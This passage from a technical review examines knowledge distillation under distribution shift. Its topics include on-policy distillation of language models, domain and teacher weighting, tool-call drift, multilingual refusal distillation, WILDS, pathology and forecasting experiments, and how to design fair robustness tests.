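Results for text generation are more mixed. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained student models on English mathematics problems and tested them on Chinese problems, chains of several problems and computer code. On-policy distillation improved performance on all three, but the gains depended strongly on whether the teacher and student came from the same base model.

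Students approached their teacher's accuracy, even on tests unlike the training data, when the teacher had the same origin. Teachers from another base model mainly improved performance on the kind of problem used in training. A 7-billion-parameter student ended up much weaker with a more accurate 14-billion-parameter teacher of different origin than with a 7-billion-parameter teacher of the same origin. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared origin indicates that the two models solve problems in compatible ways.

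The difficulty of the training problems hardly mattered. Problems the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful as those it always solved. The student evidently learned the teacher's way of reasoning, including its weaknesses, more than its answers. A teacher that was worse than the student at science lowered the student's science score even when all the training prompts were about mathematics.

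Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, found that distilled models lost accuracy on harder problems. They made three specialist teachers by training Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on different sets of mathematics problems, and distilled each teacher into the original model. On tests similar to the training data, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

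Some of this loss is unsurprising because of how the researchers divided the tests. They counted a test as in-distribution only if all three teachers scored above 97% of the original model's result, so on every test they called out-of-distribution, at least one teacher had become worse than the original model.

Another experiment avoided much of this problem by using Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which generally outperformed the student on the harder tests too. The student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on familiar tests but still fell 3.0 points below its starting score on harder ones. Li and colleagues' result may help explain this drop, since the two Qwen models have different base models. Wang and colleagues eliminated the loss by combining a stronger teacher with broader training data.

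The experiments also included tasks that require two skills at once. A student that learned from one teacher for code and another for long documents improved at each skill separately. But on code problems that required reading long documents, it scored about the same as before distillation, below both teachers. Across three such combinations of skills, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher.

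A weak teacher can make a student worse even when the task stays the same. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a student's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 56.7% to about 50% after it learned from a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%. The researchers then replaced the training signal $A_t$ with the change in the teacher's log-probability caused by the teacher's own reinforcement learning. The student reached 63.1% with this signal, because it transferred what the teacher had learned without the limits of the teacher's size.

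*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similarly uneven effect outside mathematics. After ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics alone, a student's score on difficult science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4, while its instruction-following score fell from 26.3 to 25.9. Reinforcement learning may sometimes generalise better than distillation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning transferred well between domains, while on-policy self-distillation was more likely to overfit the phrasing of one domain.

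### Weighting domains by the gap to the teacher

Broader data raise the question of how much of each domain to include. DDK, a method from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DDK*, gives more training text to domains where the student is furthest behind its teacher. For domain $i$, it measures each model's perplexity on 500 validation samples and computes

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{student perplexity}}{\text{teacher perplexity}} = e^{\ell^S_i - \ell^T_i}$$

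where $\ell^S_i$ and $\ell^T_i$ are the models' average losses per token. Every 1,000 steps, it updates the share $r_i$ of each of the $N$ domains in the training text:

$$r_i^{\text{new}} = \frac12\,\frac{r_i\,e^{\rho_i}}{\sum_j r_j\,e^{\rho_j}} + \frac{1}{2N}$$

Suppose there are two domains, books and code. The student's perplexity is 12 on books and 3.6 on code, and the teacher's is 8 and 3. The student-to-teacher ratios are 1.5 and 1.2, and if they stay the same, the shares settle at 57% books and 43% code. With ten domains, the last term guarantees each domain a share of at least 5%.

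The update resembles group DRO but uses the gap to the teacher instead of the loss. A domain that is equally hard for both models gets no extra text, so the student doesn't train more on text that neither model can predict. But the update doesn't use the deployment proportions, so it can favour a domain that users rarely need. It can also keep adding text from a domain that the student is too small to learn.

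Liu and colleagues distilled a model with 14 billion parameters into one with 1.8 billion, using data from ten domains. The student averaged 55.4% over 11 benchmarks with DDK and 52.9% with ordinary distillation. With another teacher and student, the averages were 29.3% and 26.2%.

About two fifths of the gain for the first pair came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval, where the score rose from 15.6% to 27.1%. This rise is hard to attribute to the domain weights. Liu and colleagues report that the gap to the teacher was minimal on The Stack, the main collection of code, so the rule would probably have added little code from it. The benchmarks show better general performance, but they don't test robustness to a particular change in the mixture.

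Later methods combine domain weights with on-policy training. *MOPD* trains a separate teacher for each domain by reinforcement learning, then has the student write responses and sends each to the teacher for its domain. *Open-MOPD* (2026) adjusts the strength of the training signal in mathematics, code and instruction following according to the remaining gap in each, much as DDK adjusts the amount of text. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) divides each domain's signal by the spread of its log-probability differences, so that no teacher dominates just because its differences vary more.

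None of these weights can confine a teacher's influence to its own domain. Li and colleagues found that it spread to other domains, so changing the proportions of the mixture improved some skills at the expense of others. An engineer who adds mathematics prompts to correct a weakness in that subject should also retest code and instruction following.

### Checking the teacher's guidance

On-policy training moves part of the prefix problem to the teacher, which must score student text that it might never have generated. For example, after an unusual but valid step, the teacher may assign low probabilities to the rest of a correct solution.

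Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, use known answers to detect such conflicts. They average $A_t$ over a response to obtain $G$, which is positive if the teacher finds the response more likely than the student does. A program checks the final answer and sets $R$ to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method keeps a response only if

$$(2R-1)\,G \ge 0$$

The filter discards correct responses that the teacher would discourage and wrong ones that the teacher would encourage. This gives each response a weight of 0 or 1. Average accuracy over seven mathematics tests rose from 40.7% to 45.9% for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 44.3% to 49.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The training prompts were also about mathematics, so these gains don't establish that the filter helps in new domains.

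With several teachers, one can check their own answers before training. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Whoever Is Right*, did this for chemistry, materials science and physics questions. The teacher assigned to a question's subject was right only 52.9% of the time, but at least one of the three teachers was right on 65.7% of the questions. Their method, MT-SDPO, has four steps:

1. Every teacher answers every training question, and a program compares the answers with the correct ones.
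2. The student writes eight responses to each question.
3. For each wrong response, the teachers that answered the question correctly write comments. A filter removes comments that reveal the answer.
4. A slowly updated copy of the student reads these comments, along with a correct response by the student if there is one. The student learns to match this copy's probabilities without seeing the extra text.

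The results for Qwen3-8B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training | Average accuracy | Weakest subject |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.5 | 49.3 |
| Teacher chosen by subject | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| All teachers, answers not checked | 60.6 | 55.1 |
| All teachers with correct answers | 67.1 | 64.1 |

Checking the answers clearly helped when all three teachers could contribute. Its advantage over choosing a teacher by subject is less certain, because each subject had only 79 test questions, and the difference of about two points in the weakest subject amounts to fewer than two questions.

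Among other students, the method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points for OLMo-3-7B but lowered it by 2.6 to 4.0 points for two smaller Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy in the weakest subject also fell, by 6.8 points. The test covered the same three subjects as training. The method needs questions with known answers, so it can identify a teacher that is right about an unusual training question but can't verify teachers on unlabelled questions from a new domain.

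### Token weights and the drift towards tool use

Weights can also vary from one token to the next. A simple rule would give the teacher less weight where its probabilities have high entropy, for instance after a confusing prefix. But entropy can also be high where many tokens would be good choices, such as at the start of a sentence, and a teacher can assign high probability to a wrong token, a problem that also affects confidence weights for image teachers. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) mentions objectives that account for the teacher's uncertainty, but evidence that entropy weights help under distribution shift is lacking.

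*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) found that when a student model has several teachers, the preferred teacher varies between tokens. It selects a teacher for each token using a majority vote and the KL divergence. The vote carries the risk described earlier for image classifiers, because teachers with similar training can make the same mistake.

A few tokens can matter far more than the rest. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter student with one teacher for calling software tools and another for answering directly. The 1% of tokens with the largest divergences accounted for 41% of the total divergence. The student wrongly called tools on 14.2% of the prompts that needed a direct answer. A model trained on a mixture of both kinds of example did so on 4.9%, but it made only 75.5% of the calls that were needed, compared with the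 student's 91.5%.

Much of the excess tool calling arose because each teacher returned only its 32 most likely tokens at each position, to reduce communication. For the teacher that answered directly, these tokens contained 99.99% of the probability but included the token that opens a tool call on only 0.4% of prompts. On the other prompts, the loss ignored that token, so nothing directly lowered the excessive probability the student gave it. Giving the direct answers more weight could not restore this correction, because it would only multiply a gradient of zero.

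Shen and colleagues then added the missing token to the teacher's list. Adding it only at the first position reduced tool calls there from 13.4% to 3.1%, but the student called tools later in the response instead, so the total barely changed. Adding it at every position reduced unnecessary calls to 3.7%, but the student also made fewer of the necessary calls, down from 91.5% to 79.1%.

The experiment also shows that one early token can determine the rest of a text. When the researchers forced the student to begin with the wrong kind of response, its later divergence from the tool teacher was about 27 times as high as after the right beginning, and its divergence from the other teacher was 2.7 times as high. Such decisions can be found with less computation by combining the teacher's 32 most likely tokens with the student's 32. On the direct-answer prompts, the combined set averaged about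 38 tokens and always included the tool-call token, and using it restored almost all of the missing correction.

### Do refusals carry over to new languages?

A refusal, like the decision to call a tool, often depends on the first few tokens. A student can learn to refuse harmful requests in the training examples but fail to refuse them when the wording or language changes. Distillation can also weaken refusals the student had already learned.

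*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The researchers collected its responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in several languages, written to make a model ignore its safety rules. They trained Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B on the refusals, then tested them on MultiJail, a different collection of multilingual jailbreaks.

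After distillation, the attacks succeeded more often against all three students, by up to 16.6 percentage points. All three had already been trained to follow instructions, so imitating the teacher probably disrupted some of their existing safety behaviour. Removing the teacher's more nuanced "boundary" refusals from the training data reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, but the students still became worse at solving school mathematics problems.

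This training was off-policy because the students imitated text that the teacher had generated. A student that begins to comply with a harmful request in its own words may have no training on how to stop. On-policy distillation could provide that training if the teacher detects the danger in the student's text. The experiment did not compare the two approaches, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from using the teacher's text instead of the students' own.

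*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a method that can use either source. The teacher is the same model as the student, given an instruction to reason in English before answering in the user's language. The student learns to respond the same way without it, and a weighting rule emphasises the tokens most relevant to safety. Li and colleagues' results make the shared origin promising, but they cover mathematics, code, science and instruction following, not refusals. The method also depends on the model being safer in English. If an attack already succeeds in English, the teacher passes on the unsafe answer.

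## Do the gains hold under shifts that occur in practice?

Distillation has sometimes helped small models cope with natural shifts, such as a move to a new hospital, but few studies have tested this. In some of the best results, much of the gain came from also training the student on unlabelled data from the new setting. There is little evidence that context-dependent weights increase the gains further.

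### What makes a shift realistic

In a realistic test, the difference between training and test data comes from the application. A model might be trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, or trained on old satellite images and tested on recent ones. Researchers can also create a shift by colouring digits, pasting birds onto new backgrounds or removing a group from the training set. This lets them study one cause at a time, whereas a natural shift usually changes several things at once. A new hospital may have different scanners, staining procedures and patients, so the inputs, class frequencies and group proportions can all change.

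Models that are robust to artificial shifts may not be robust to natural ones. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and a method that helped on a standard image dataset but consistently hurt performance on satellite images. ShiftKD's datasets use changes in artistic style and altered correlations, so they are a limited guide to practice.

The table shows results for ordinary training and group DRO, both without distillation, on five of the ten datasets in the WILDS benchmark. The task in Camelyon17 is to find tumours in tissue slides, in iWildCam to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras, and in FMoW to classify land use in satellite images. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

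| Dataset and measure | Main change in the test | Without the shift | With the shift | With the shift, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Amazon reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | New users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
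| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | Group proportions | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

For the last two datasets, the figure without the shift is average accuracy.

Group DRO helped only on CivilComments, the one dataset in WILDS whose test set contains no new domains. This fits the theory, since reweighting can correct the proportions of domains in the training data but cannot add data from a missing domain, such as a new hospital. Much of the 14-point gain on CivilComments may also come from training on minority groups more often. Two other methods reached about 66%, and Koh and colleagues attribute those methods' gains to an implementation that sampled minority groups more heavily.

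A model may score low in a new setting because the new cases are harder, rather than because of the shift. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to detect where they grow close together. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues also trained a model, where possible, on data that included the test domains and evaluated it on those domains. In records of police stops in New York, they found large differences in performance between racial groups and locations. Training that targeted the groups with the worst results did not reduce these differences, so the shift was not their cause.

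Koh and colleagues also chose the WILDS datasets for their large drops in performance, so the benchmark is not a random sample of natural shifts. They left out datasets with modest drops, including several changes of time and product category in online reviews. The results show how much a natural shift can reduce performance, but not how often large drops occur.

### Distillation on WILDS

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled data to eight of the benchmark's datasets. One of the methods it tested, Noisy Student, is a form of distillation in which a teacher labels the new inputs and a student trains on them and the original labelled data. Its purpose is to adapt a model to new data, not to make it smaller.

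With unlabelled images from the test domains, Noisy Student raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 82.0% to 86.7% and worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 34.8% to 37.8%. On iWildCam, where the unlabelled images came from other cameras, macro F1 stayed at about 32. Unlabelled data from the test domains did not always help. Scores fell slightly for detecting wheat heads and predicting the activity of molecules. The correlation between actual wealth and wealth predicted from satellite images fell from 0.49 to 0.42, though results varied widely between runs.

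Data augmentation alone, a simpler change, had already raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 70.8% to 82.0%, more than twice the gain from Noisy Student. On FMoW, a model trained with the true labels for the additional images reached 58.7%, a gain of 24 percentage points, whereas the teacher's labels added only 3.

Zhong, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-DMoE*, came closer to context-adaptive weighting. Their method has four steps:

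1. Train several teachers, called experts, on different groups of training domains.
2. Collect between 24 and 75 unlabelled images from a new domain and compute every expert's features for them.
3. Combine these features into one target, using a small transformer network trained for this purpose.
4. Move the student one gradient step towards the target, then use the student alone for the remaining images.

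The test used a very small version of MobileNet V2. ARM-BN, one of the comparison methods, also adapts to unlabelled images from the new domain, but it has only one model and no experts.

| Test of the small network | No teacher | ARM-BN | Meta-DMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 69.0 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 56.7 | 54.8 | 59.5 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 15.7 | 17.9 | 26.9 |
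| FMoW, average accuracy | 40.0 | 29.0 | 37.9 |

On Camelyon17, Meta-DMoE was 18.1 points more accurate than the same network without a teacher. But ARM-BN gained 16.6 points without any experts, and the 1.5-point difference is within the variation between runs. The experts seem to have been more useful on FMoW, where Meta-DMoE beat ARM-BN by 9.0 points in the worst region. However, Meta-DMoE's average accuracy on FMoW was still 2.1 points below that of the network without a teacher.

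Zhong and colleagues also compared ways of combining the experts, using a larger student on iWildCam. Plain averaging gave 69.7% accuracy, a learned weighted sum 70.7% and the transformer 77.2%. A single network trained in the ordinary way reached 71.6%, so it was more accurate than both averaging and the weighted sum. The weighted sum had a higher macro F1 than the single network, 32.8 against 31.0, which suggests that it helped with rare species. The transformer's advantage is larger, but its output is not restricted to a weighted average of the experts.

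### Pathology slides and changing records

Laboratories prepare and scan tissue differently, which affects the large pathology models that might act as teachers. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that ten such models varied widely in their sensitivity to the medical centre a slide came from. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the problem persisted in a later benchmark of 20 models and 34 centres. It also cites a study in which scanning the same slides on different devices changed the models' calibration but had little effect on their ability to rank cases. Larger models in that study were not reliably more robust, so an engineer choosing a teacher should test it on several scanners instead of relying on its size.

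In *DistillPath*, Kaspar, Ignatov and Boeva (2026) distilled each of four pathology models into a student with 22 million parameters. They measured robustness with PLISM, a benchmark that compares a model's representations of the same tissue under different stains and scanners. The small model scored 0.307 before distillation, and the four students scored between 0.447 and 0.495.

This is encouraging because the stains and scanners are real and all four students improved. But PLISM measures consistency, not diagnostic accuracy, and a model that represented all tissue identically would be perfectly consistent. The students also received 50,000 extra training steps with altered colours that the undistilled model did not. Giving that model similar training without a teacher would show how much of the gain came from distillation. Kaspar and colleagues ran each distillation only once.

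Recent work on tables of records that change over time, such as industrial data, concerns ordinary models more than distilled ones. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that most adaptive methods need data from the target domain in advance, which isn't available when the target is the future. It also reports that boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, remain competitive when trained carefully. A distilled network for such data should therefore have to beat boosted trees.

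How researchers split the data can affect this comparison. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) improved results by changing how it split the records in time, which reduced both validation bias and the delay between training and deployment. If a new weighting method is tested with a better split than the methods it is compared with, researchers may attribute gains from the split to the weights.

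### Forecasting weather, carbon flux and soil moisture

*When to Trust, How to Distill* (Dey, Matin and colleagues, KDD 2026 data-mining conference) is the most direct recent attempt to apply context-adaptive weighting to practical data. Its method, GUARD, distils two large forecasting models, TimesFM and Chronos, into a student with 0.3 million parameters, without training the teachers on the new data.

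A small network called the router chooses the teachers' weights. Its inputs include the latest value, the recent trend and variability, and the teachers' own estimates of their uncertainty. During training it learns to predict weights based on the teachers' actual errors:

$$a_{\text{TimesFM}} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{Chronos}}}{\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{TimesFM}} + \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{Chronos}}}$$

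Here MSE is the mean squared error on one stretch of data. If the MSE is 1 for TimesFM and 3 for Chronos, TimesFM should get a weight of 75%.

A second network sets a temperature $\tau$, which determines how much the student learns from the combined forecast $\mu$. Leaving out a term that keeps the router from relying on one teacher too early, the loss for a student forecast $\hat y$ and true value $y$ is

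$$(\hat y - y)^2 + \frac{0.3}{\tau^2}\,(\hat y - \mu)^2$$

Raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 cuts the teachers' influence by a factor of 100. The aim is to weaken their influence when they are uncertain or disagree, since either may mean that the data are unlike the data they were trained on.

The main baseline is the same student with equal teacher weights and $\tau$ fixed at 1. The table gives root mean squared errors, in standard deviations of the training data, for forecasts 6, 18 and 36 steps ahead (6, 12 and 18 for soil moisture). ETTm1 and ETTh1 contain temperature readings from electricity transformers. The last column gives the lowest error at each horizon among four other forecasting models trained on the data.

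| Data | Fixed weights | Router only | GUARD | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0.167 / 0.195 / 0.234 | 0.131 / 0.173 / 0.227 | 0.095 / 0.138 / 0.193 | 0.163 / 0.159 / 0.249 |
| Carbon flux | 0.186 / 0.219 / 0.270 | 0.155 / 0.172 / 0.206 | 0.105 / 0.150 / 0.202 | 0.195 / 0.191 / 0.220 |
| ETTm1 | 0.869 / 0.852 / 0.809 | 0.789 / 0.805 / 0.783 | 0.829 / 0.778 / 0.701 | 0.938 / 0.895 / 0.799 |
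| ETTh1 | 0.799 / 0.782 / 0.778 | 0.783 / 0.814 / 0.849 | 0.800 / 0.771 / 0.732 | 0.699 / 0.622 / 0.706 |
| Soil moisture | – | – | 0.198 / 0.203 / 0.217 | 0.235 / 0.242 / 0.301 |

Compared with fixed weights, GUARD reduced the error by 18% to 43% on weather, 25% to 44% on carbon flux and 5% to 13% on ETTm1. On ETTh1, results ranged from no improvement to a 6% reduction, and another model was better at every horizon. The paper's headline figure, an average reduction of 28.3%, compares GUARD with the average of the other forecasting models.

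These results show that adaptive weights can do much better than fixed ones when the teachers are poor, but not that the teachers helped. The only comparison with a student trained without teachers is in an appendix, on weather validation data 18 steps ahead. The error was 0.199 without teachers and 0.203 with the distillation weight of 0.3 that Dey and colleagues used in their main experiments. A weight of 0.1 gave an error of 0.187, 6% lower than without teachers, so a little distillation can help modestly.

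The carbon flux result is the hardest to interpret, but the gain over fixed weights probably comes from ignoring the teachers. Dey and colleagues report that teacher errors exceeded 400 standard deviations and that $\tau$ rose above 6,000, which reduces the distillation weight to less than one hundred-millionth. The student then learns almost nothing from the teachers, yet they conclude that even teachers with such large errors contain useful knowledge.

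The teachers' errors are also hard to reconcile with the baseline. With $\tau$ at 1, the forecast that minimises the loss is about 23% of the way from the true value to the teachers' forecast. If the teachers' forecast were consistently 400 standard deviations off, the student would be off by about 90, yet its error was only 0.186. The teachers' figures may therefore reflect a difference in units more than a distribution shift.

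High temperatures alone do not show that the second network has detected bad teachers. No term in the loss penalises a high $\tau$, so training can always reduce the loss by raising it. On the weather data, however, the temperatures stayed near 1.

The router adapted only slightly to context. On weather data, the weight on TimesFM fell from 0.67 in the calmest periods to 0.62 in the most volatile. Yet TimesFM beat Chronos in 64% of calm periods and 82% of volatile ones, which suggests the weight should have risen. Win rates don't measure the size of the errors, so the router was not necessarily wrong, but its choices need a more direct test.

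Adding a third teacher, Moirai, did not help, because its errors had a correlation of 0.998 with those of Chronos. Dey and colleagues recommend checking that a new teacher makes different mistakes before including it.

The study is only a partly natural test of distribution shift. The weather, soil and electricity data are real measurements, and the test periods come after the training periods, but the carbon flux data come from a simulation of farmland. The study does not measure how much the later data differ from the earlier data or test the student at a new weather station or farm.

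### Image corruptions and attacks

Mansourian, Babaei and Kasaei report in *Enriching Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Modal Teacher Fusion* that their method, RichKD, makes students more robust to distribution shift. RichKD combines the logits of an ordinary teacher with those of CLIP, using fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The full method also combines their internal features, but the robustness tests used only the logits.

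None of these tests involves a natural shift. The researchers altered CIFAR-100 images with five artificial corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated snow, and with two kinds of adversarial attack, which change an image slightly to cause an error. The main experiments also include ordinary tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but none on images from a new camera, place or other natural domain.

On the corrupted images, RichKD averaged 43.5% accuracy, compared with 41.5% for plain distillation. The gain ranged from 0.6 points with noise to 3.9 points with simulated splashes. But RichKD was also 2.0 points more accurate on clean images, at 75.3% against 73.3%. Both students lost 31.8 points to the corruptions, so by this measure RichKD is no less sensitive to corruption than plain distillation.

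The paper also reports top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the student's five most likely. The average gain is 7.2 points, but one figure behind it appears to be a misprint, because the top-5 accuracy given for plain distillation on blurred images is identical to RichKD's ordinary accuracy. Excluding blurred images, the average gain is 2.4 points.

RichKD uses fixed weights, so it does not test context-adaptive weighting either. Mansourian and colleagues suggest that future work could choose the weights for each input. They also warn that CLIP may be less useful in fields poorly represented in its training data, such as medical imaging, where many natural shifts matter most.

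### What a fair test must control

Every method in a comparison should have access to the same information. If context-adaptive weighting uses hospital labels, group DRO should get them too, and if one student adapts to 64 unlabelled images from the new hospital, the other students should too. Otherwise the test may measure the value of the extra data, as the Camelyon17 results show.

Researchers should also choose settings such as the temperature without using labels from deployment. WILDS provides separate validation domains for this. In iWildCam, for example, the training, validation and test images come from three separate sets of cameras. Koh and colleagues found that choosing models on validation domains not seen in training worked at least as well as choosing them on ones that were.

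Evaluating these gains requires a baseline model of the same size as the student, trained without a teacher but with the same pre-training, augmentation and group information. On CivilComments, AGRE-KD beat plain averaging of its teachers but not a small network debiased directly. The evaluation also needs a baseline with fixed, equal teacher weights, to separate the benefit of having several teachers from the benefit of adapting their weights.

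The test should report average and worst-group accuracy together. On FMoW, Meta-DMoE had 11.2 points higher worst-region accuracy than a small network trained without a teacher, but 2.1 points lower average accuracy. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the model's users are.

The worst group also needs enough cases. Suppose it consists of 40 patients from one hospital. Student A diagnoses 28 of them correctly and student B 30, so B leads by five percentage points, 75% to 70%. The students differ on eight patients, of whom B is right about five and A about three. If they were equally good, B would be right about at least five of those eight with a probability of

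$$\frac{\binom85+\binom86+\binom87+\binom88}{2^8} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 36\%$$

A lead of this size is therefore very weak evidence for B. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 9 points in A's favour to 19 in B's. If B really were five points better and the students still differed on a fifth of patients, a study would need about 620 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The GroupDistil heart-scan tests had 6 and 16 patients.

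Small groups can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model is 80% accurate in each of ten hospitals and the test includes 40 patients from each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 70% by chance alone. Researchers should therefore report the number of cases and the uncertainty for every group, and confirm the worst group's result on new patients.

A test of context weights should also include contexts absent from training. Zhong and colleagues simulated unseen contexts during training by hiding the expert trained on the current domain. For their larger students, this raised accuracy on iWildCam from 74.1% to 77.2% but lowered worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 36.8% to 35.4%.

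Wrongly identified contexts need a separate test, in which researchers deliberately mislabel the context of a known share of the training examples. Suppose an emergency specialist assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer on an emergency call, and an ordinary model assigns it 0.3. With 90% of the weight on the specialist, the student's target is 0.84. If the system mistakes the call for an ordinary one and reverses the weights, the target falls to 0.36, compared with 0.60 from plain averaging. If a fifth of emergencies are misidentified, the average target is 0.74, which looks better than plain averaging. But if those calls have something in common, such as a caller with an unfamiliar accent, the student will learn to do worse on that group.
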